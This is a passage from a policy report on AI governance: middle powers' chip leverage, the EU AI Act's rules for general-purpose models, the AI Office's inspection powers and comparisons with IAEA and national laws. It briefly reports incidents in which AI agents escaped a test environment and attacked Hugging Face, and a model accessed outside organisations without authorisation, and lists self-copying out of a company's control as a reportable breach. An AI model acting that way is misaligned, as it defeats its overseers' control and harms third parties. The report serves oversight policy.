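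Withholding materials or memory would take effect faster. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits, and factories cannot stockpile years' worth because it spoils in storage. Two of the three makers of fast memory for AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean, so a Korean embargo would cause a severe shortage. It would also hand their best customers to the third maker, Micron, which is American.

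Japan has tried something similar. In July 2019, during a political dispute, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running on existing stocks and supplies from elsewhere, and the Korean government paid companies to make the materials at home. Japanese suppliers of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, lost much of their Korean business. Japan eased the controls in 2023. The United States has far more money than South Korea to build replacements, though replacing the most specialised products might take years.

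Taiwan has the most immediate leverage but is the least free to use it, because its government relies on American weapons and on possible American help in a war with China. Most countries also do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which would make it hard for it to join a treaty.

Any of these embargoes would also hurt the countries imposing it. Japan's Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which depend on the same factories and memory. Leicht calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks desperate governments might still try it if AI ruined their economies. Brookings also advises against threats, arguing that mutual dependence gives each side a reason for restraint and that threats would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

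Access to European consumers is the easiest form of leverage to use in small amounts, because a regulator can delay one product or fine one company. A ban on photoresist, by contrast, affects a whole industry. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. Leicht expects this effect to fade. He argues that foreign rules work best when officials settle them quietly, but AI is now a prominent political subject, and any developer that finds a rule burdensome can ask the US administration for help. The EU's AI Act, which already sets conditions for the largest models, is the best test of whether he is right.

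An AI agency might get more from these suppliers by asking for information. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could require their companies to report shipments of machines, memory and finished chips to a chip registry. Companies would object to sharing sales data, and Washington might too. But American developers would still get their chips, so mandatory reporting would be a much smaller provocation than an embargo.

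### Money, dependence and a third competitor

The most obvious objection to these plans is the gap in investment between the United States and the middle powers. According to Brookings, five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend as much in 18 days as the EU's gigafactory tender is meant to raise in total. The gap matters most for a joint frontier model. It matters least for an inspectorate, because a few rich countries could fund an agency with a budget the size of the IAEA's without American money.

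Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership need not match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral built models close to the frontier for less money and a public project would not have to earn quick profits. These examples are now weaker, since American developers say Chinese companies saved money by training on the outputs of American models, and Brookings reports that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware, Microsoft's money and selling computing capacity. A joint project might produce a good model about a year behind the leading ones. This would protect members if they were suddenly cut off from those models, but it would be less useful for studying the newest dangers.

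Countries that build their own data centres still depend on the United States. CNAS points out that a country that leaves an American cloud service for a national data centre usually fills it with American chips. Washington could attach conditions to those chips, to cloud contracts or to military cooperation. Brookings suggests stockpiling processors, writing software that can move between suppliers and keeping downloadable models in reserve. These measures would help a country get through a few months of pressure, such as another order like the one in June 2026, but they would not replace American troops or missile defences.

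Middle powers also want different things. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and EU members compete over who will host the computers and whose companies will lead. South Korea wants to protect its chip industry, and Canada wants to sell its cheap energy. Proponents of variable geometry can reply that each coalition needs to agree only on its own issue. This approach works for a testing programme but less well for a treaty with embargoes, because the countries that control the chokepoints would bear most of the cost and the others would share the benefit.

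Leicht also objects that campaigners who announce that they will use foreign laws and treaties to restrain American companies make Americans more hostile to any treaty, including one they might have accepted. He would rather see middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and attacks and prepare for lost jobs, which would help regardless of what Washington did. But defences cannot remove every danger from a model that its developers have lost control of, and better warning would require information from those developers, so middle powers would still need some arrangement with them.

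A third frontier project could also make the race worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that an agreement to restrain AI is easier to reach while the United States and China dominate, because each could bring its allies along. Every additional developer is another party that has to agree. A joint laboratory would also be another place where a model could escape or be stolen, and its success might push American and Chinese developers to move faster.

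The blueprint's contributors reply that their project would have different aims from a company's. They say it would concentrate on reliability, and that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold its benefits from everyone else. That is plausible while the project is behind, but if it caught up, governments that had spent tens of billions of dollars to escape dependence would find it very hard to pause.

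The plan for a joint model also conflicts with the treaty to stop superintelligence, because a competitive frontier model might need hundreds of times the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft allows. Governments could start on joint purchasing, testing and inspection before deciding whether to build frontier models or stop them, since these measures are compatible with either plan.

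## The European Union's AI law and its influence abroad

The European Union (EU) already has binding rules for the most capable AI models and officials who can demand access to those models. The middle-power plans would have to negotiate both from nothing. The rules and the officials' powers come from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The chapter that matters most for AI security is a short one on general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks. Developers have had duties under this chapter since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

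### Which models and developers the law covers

The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, according to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenAI therefore has duties under EU law without any treaty between the EU and the United States.

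The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than that figure suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or influential. European Commission guidance from 2025 lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the factors it may consider.

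The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure to avoid a new round of ratifications for every revision.

*Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives developers of systemic-risk models four further duties:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
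- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act exempts AI for military purposes, and it doesn't count a model as general-purpose while a company uses it only for research, development or prototyping before putting it on the market. A laboratory could therefore keep its most capable model for its own staff and argue that the Act does not apply. The Commission could answer that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, which is a fairly strong argument if the model is later put on the market but a weak one if it never is.

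### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. Companies that sign it promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to have outsiders test their models in many cases, and to give the AI Office a report on each new model.

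The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control. It has ten days to report a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). The US–China incident channel has no published definitions or deadlines of this kind.

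Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

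A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has to convince the Commission that it meets the same duties some other way, which may mean more questions and less certainty about the outcome. That gives companies a reason to sign and probably explains why so many have, even though the Code is voluntary.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents. Under Article 91, it can request the records a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the company informally first. A formal request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

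If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Its own staff or outside experts may carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes what "access" can include. Evaluators may ask for the source code, the model's weights and the systems that host it. They may inspect and alter the model's state while interacting with it, and the Commission can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A company that could read those logs might train its next model to pass the same tests.

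Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a company to comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers during talks to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures and keep a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the company has broken the law.

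The last step is a fine, which *Article 101*, also on the Future of Life Institute's site, caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

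For many developers, losing the EU market would cost more than any fine. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a recall that stopped those sales for a year would cost it nearly seven times the maximum fine. But a recall would also cut off European customers, so the Commission would hesitate to order one over a late report.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

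According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

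On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

In October Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin about information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says they concerned two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may not have been new requests, since the subjects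 Virkkunen listed closely match the August questions.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One reason may be its exemption for research and development, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. The attack also happened before the Commission gained its new powers, although the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for almost a year.

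How well that duty worked is also disputed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post appeared. Even so, an incident in an American laboratory led to a formal inquiry by a foreign regulator within weeks, which no treaty on AI has yet achieved.

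The Commission started with the mildest of these powers, and by early December it had announced no model evaluations, orders to restrict a model or fines. Four months is not long for a regulator that has to prepare for a challenge in court, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

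### The AI Office and IAEA inspectors

Formally, the AI Office can examine more of a model than an IAEA inspector can usually examine of a nuclear plant. The two bodies also differ greatly in how they can detect activity that no one has reported to them.

| | EU AI Office | IAEA inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU law, which binds companies that sell in the EU | An agreement with each state |
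| When they check | When documents fall short or a risk needs investigation | Regularly, with some visits at short notice |
| Normal access | The model, its code, weights and hosting systems, if needed for the evaluation | Agreed points in declared plants, records and samples |
| Entry to premises | No express right in the articles on models | Yes |
| Undeclared activity | Complaints and whistleblowers | Trade data, satellite images and, under an additional protocol, wider access |
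| Penalties | The Commission can fine a company or restrict its model | The board reports to the Security Council |
| Main gap | Models that nobody offers in the EU | Most plants in the five nuclear-weapon states |

The AI Office has a clear advantage in enforcement. The Commission can fine an American company without asking the Security Council. It also has jurisdiction over companies rather than states, so the US government does not have to consent to an evaluation.

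The IAEA, which sought wider access after its failure in Iraq, is better able than the Commission to find secret work. The Commission can demand access to a model only if it knows which one to ask for. Its whistleblower tool, which opened in August, could help, but EU law would give little protection to an employee in San Francisco who used it.

The AI Office also has far fewer staff than the IAEA. Soares reports that the office has 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The IAEA has about 2,500. This comparison slightly overstates the IAEA's advantage, because it inspects hundreds of sites and has other work, while the AI Office needs to understand perhaps a dozen leading developers. But those developers employ thousands of engineers, and a thorough evaluation of one model can take a specialist team weeks.

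The unit that would do the evaluations has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office in the 2027 budget. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

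### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before much of the original Act was due to apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the main new dates.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
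|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on content from existing AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
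| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Commission presented the amendments as overdue simplification, saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems it had to solve before the Act could work. Other evidence supports this account. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, although the deadline had been August 2025. If the high-risk rules had applied on time, many companies would not have known which standard to meet or which authority to ask.

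Critics saw a retreat, and in November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups protested that the wider Digital Omnibus, which also proposed changes to privacy law, would roll back fundamental rights. They had reason to suspect outside pressure. That July, dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies, and in November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in those rules.

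Both readings fit the delay to the high-risk rules. Poor preparation gave the Commission a good reason to postpone them, and pressure probably made it more willing to do so. The case for a retreat is much weaker on AI security. The executives had also wanted to pause the rules on general-purpose models, but those stayed in place and enforcement began on schedule. American companies have more at stake in those rules than in rules on hiring software, so the general-purpose rules would have been the obvious concession.

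### Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad and developed the theory in a 2020 book. The rules spread in two ways. Companies may follow them everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several (the de facto effect), and other governments may then copy them (the de jure effect). Companies that already comply often support this copying because they want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs.

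Bradford gives five conditions for the first kind of spread. AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | How well AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Well: about 450 million mostly prosperous people |
| The capacity to regulate | Partly: strong legal powers, but few specialists |
| Strict rules | Well: few other countries have binding duties for frontier models, and none has fines as high |
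| Targets that cannot move away | Well for services to consumers; poorly for research inside a laboratory |
| A product that companies cannot divide by market | Well for training and security; poorly for features and release dates |

The fourth condition separates consumer protection from, say, taxes on capital. An investor can avoid a European tax by moving money out of Europe, but a company that moves its headquarters out must still follow EU rules if it wants to sell to people in Madrid.

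The fifth is the hardest for AI. A developer trains a model once, so if it removes dangerous biological data from the training set to satisfy the Commission, users in Brazil get the same model. It keeps one main set of weights, so guarding them against theft to protect Europeans also protects people elsewhere. When the company tests the model before release, it also learns about the model that it sells everywhere.

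Companies can easily vary many other things by region. A company can tell roughly where users are from their internet addresses, so it can show a label in Paris and omit it in Chicago. It can also release a model in the United States three months before it does so in Europe. Outside Europe, EU law therefore has a much better chance of changing how companies build and guard models than when and to whom they offer them.

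*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that the influence the EU gets from its market size will weaken if its share of the world economy shrinks. AI could make that share shrink faster if most of the profits went to countries that own the models and data centres.

### Changed products and withheld products

The best-documented case of an AI company changing its product worldwide came from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company switched ChatGPT off there. By the time the service returned four weeks later, OpenAI had given users everywhere a way to turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training. But it added an age check only in Italy, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data only in Europe.

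Companies have also kept products out of Europe:

- **Google** opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but to the EU only that July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.
- **Apple** announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features from European iPhones because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. They arrived in April 2025.
- **Meta** said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming models that handle images in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licences for some of its later downloadable models withheld them from people and companies based in the EU.

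These cases show how companies respond to European rules in general, though none depended mainly on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, most of which had yet to apply. Two of the three delays ended within a year, which suggests that the European market is too valuable to give up for long. But the companies were also able to wait, so Europe had less influence than its size implies.

Any effect of the Code of Practice on what companies do outside the EU is harder to show. Signatories now have published plans for handling severe risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI already had such plans in 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write them. Meta published one in 2025 but still refused to sign the Code. The drafters seem to have written down what careful companies were already doing and added deadlines and a regulator. These additions may stop a company from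 quietly dropping its plan when a competitor gets ahead, which would be useful but almost impossible for outsiders to see.

European users can also lose access to AI models without any decision by European regulators, as they did for about 18 days after the US government's order of June 2026.

### South Korea, Brazil, California and New York

Governments that legislated after the EU have copied its approach to varying degrees. The table shows each text as the legislature passed it, or as one chamber passed it in Brazil's case, and includes New York's later amendments.

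| | Status | Compute threshold | Serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model duties since August 2025 | 10^25 (presumption) | Report without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | 10^26, with other criteria | Monitor them and have a plan to respond | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | None fixed | Report to the regulator | 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation |
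| California | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Due to apply from January 2027 | 10^26 | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

South Korea's law seems closest to the EU's. It has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk uses, requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. However, its fines are too small to matter to a frontier developer, even if charged daily, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Brazil's bill also sorts AI by risk and adds requirements for general-purpose systems.

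The California and New York laws take their threshold of 10^26 operations from an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own figure. They leave out the EU's long list of high-risk uses and focus on catastrophic harm from a few very large models. They require companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. These core duties still resemble the Code's, so a company that has prepared for one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others.

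California goes further than the EU by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state has a better claim to that information than the EU does, because most of the laboratories are in California. But it is also more exposed to pressure from the federal government, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

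This is modest evidence for the de jure effect. The EU legislated early, and other countries have adopted its categories, especially those that had already copied its privacy law. But legislators tended to leave out the strictest parts. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no fines, and none of the other four laws or bills gives officials powers over a model as broad as the Commission's. So far, other countries have copied the EU's paperwork requirements more than its inspection powers.

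### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden, signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

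The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, so no single country has a veto. It had not met this low threshold by the end of 2025. The mine-ban treaty moved faster, taking effect 15 months after it opened for signature even though it needed 40 ratifications.

The convention's members promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They do not have to apply the convention to national security, and defence is outside it altogether. Governments must follow its principles themselves but can choose how to deal with private companies, a choice American negotiators had pressed for. The convention sets no compute threshold, does not require tests of frontier models and provides for no inspectors. It depends on reports from each member and discussion among all of them.

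The treaty would therefore add little to an AI agency's powers, but it shows the risk of making concessions to win an American signature. Other countries accepted weaker duties for companies partly to keep the United States involved. Within five months of signing, the United States had a president who opposed global governance of AI.

### The Dublin talks and Europe's dependence

European leaders have recently talked about building AI at least as much as about controlling it. In Dublin on 13 November 2026, they met Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has warned for years that AI could escape human control. They discussed how to build up European companies and develop AI responsibly (Euronews, *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry*, 2026). On 30 November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI strategy said Europe had 12 to 18 months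 to catch up with the United States and China, and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

Fast certification, which lets a hospital buy a European model sooner, need not stop the AI Office from testing the largest models thoroughly. But the loudest calls in Europe are for fewer rules, and a government that wants Mistral to catch up has less reason to support new duties for frontier developers. France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on frontier models when the EU negotiated the Act in 2023.

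Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to CFG. Its offices and public services use American models, and its data centres run mostly on American chips. The Dutch monopoly on chipmaking machines gives Europe strong leverage, but using it would be slow and risky. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, many European companies would lose a tool they use every day and have no equally good replacement.

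Washington can exploit this. Soares reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The fine is evidence that such threats do not always work, although competition law is backed by decades of court rulings, unlike the AI Act. Euronews reports that some governments also worry that the wider Pax Silica pact would limit their freedom to regulate.

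American AI companies also depend on European users. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature alone, and it would not want to lose them to Google or Mistral over a request for documents. The Commission will probably have the best chance of success if it asks for measures that cost a company much less than the EU market is worth, such as tests, incident reports and better security.

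### Writing the rules and checking them

The EU has more influence over the wording of AI rules than over what AI laboratories do. CFG recommends promoting the Code of Practice as a worldwide baseline for safety. The code's main advantage is that five of the largest American technology companies and AI developers have already signed it. An AI agency could adopt the code's definitions and deadlines instead of spending years writing its own. Canada, Japan or South Korea could do the same without waiting for an agency.

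Checking compliance requires equipment that both sides trust and people who can find hidden abilities in a model. CFG also proposes that Europe develop such equipment, including chip tracking and tamper-evident records, and offer it to countries that do not trust each other. The EU is not neutral, since it regulates American companies and belongs to an American-led supply-chain alliance, but China might still prefer European equipment to American. CFG suggests paying government specialists close to industry rates. This may be the quickest improvement available, because the AI Office's present staff could use its legal powers on only a few models at a time.

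The EU has no resident inspectors at AI companies, and its closest step so far is a planned workshop on "embedded evaluations". On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to the workshop, to be held in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In such evaluations, independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as employees. They might see unreleased models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The AI Office wants advice on how long evaluators should stay, who should decide whether they are qualified, and when a company may delay or black out their findings.

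Evaluators who attend a company's meetings and read its internal messages could detect some undeclared work, because they would hear about projects that never appear on a list of models. They would work mostly in California, where the AI Act gives the Commission no clear right to place them, so a first trial would need a willing company.

An international agency could also work through the Commission. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, and it could choose people the agency had trained, provided they were independent of developers and could keep secrets. Their findings would belong to the Commission. The Act allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable agreement, but an international agency may not count as one, so the EU might have to change the law before the agency's inspectors could read a report on an American model.

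The US government could stop even this by forbidding companies to give weights or source code to foreign officials. A developer that received such an order and a demand from the Commission could not obey both. It might pay the fine, or withdraw the model from Europe and lose the revenue, and in either case the AI Office would not see the model.
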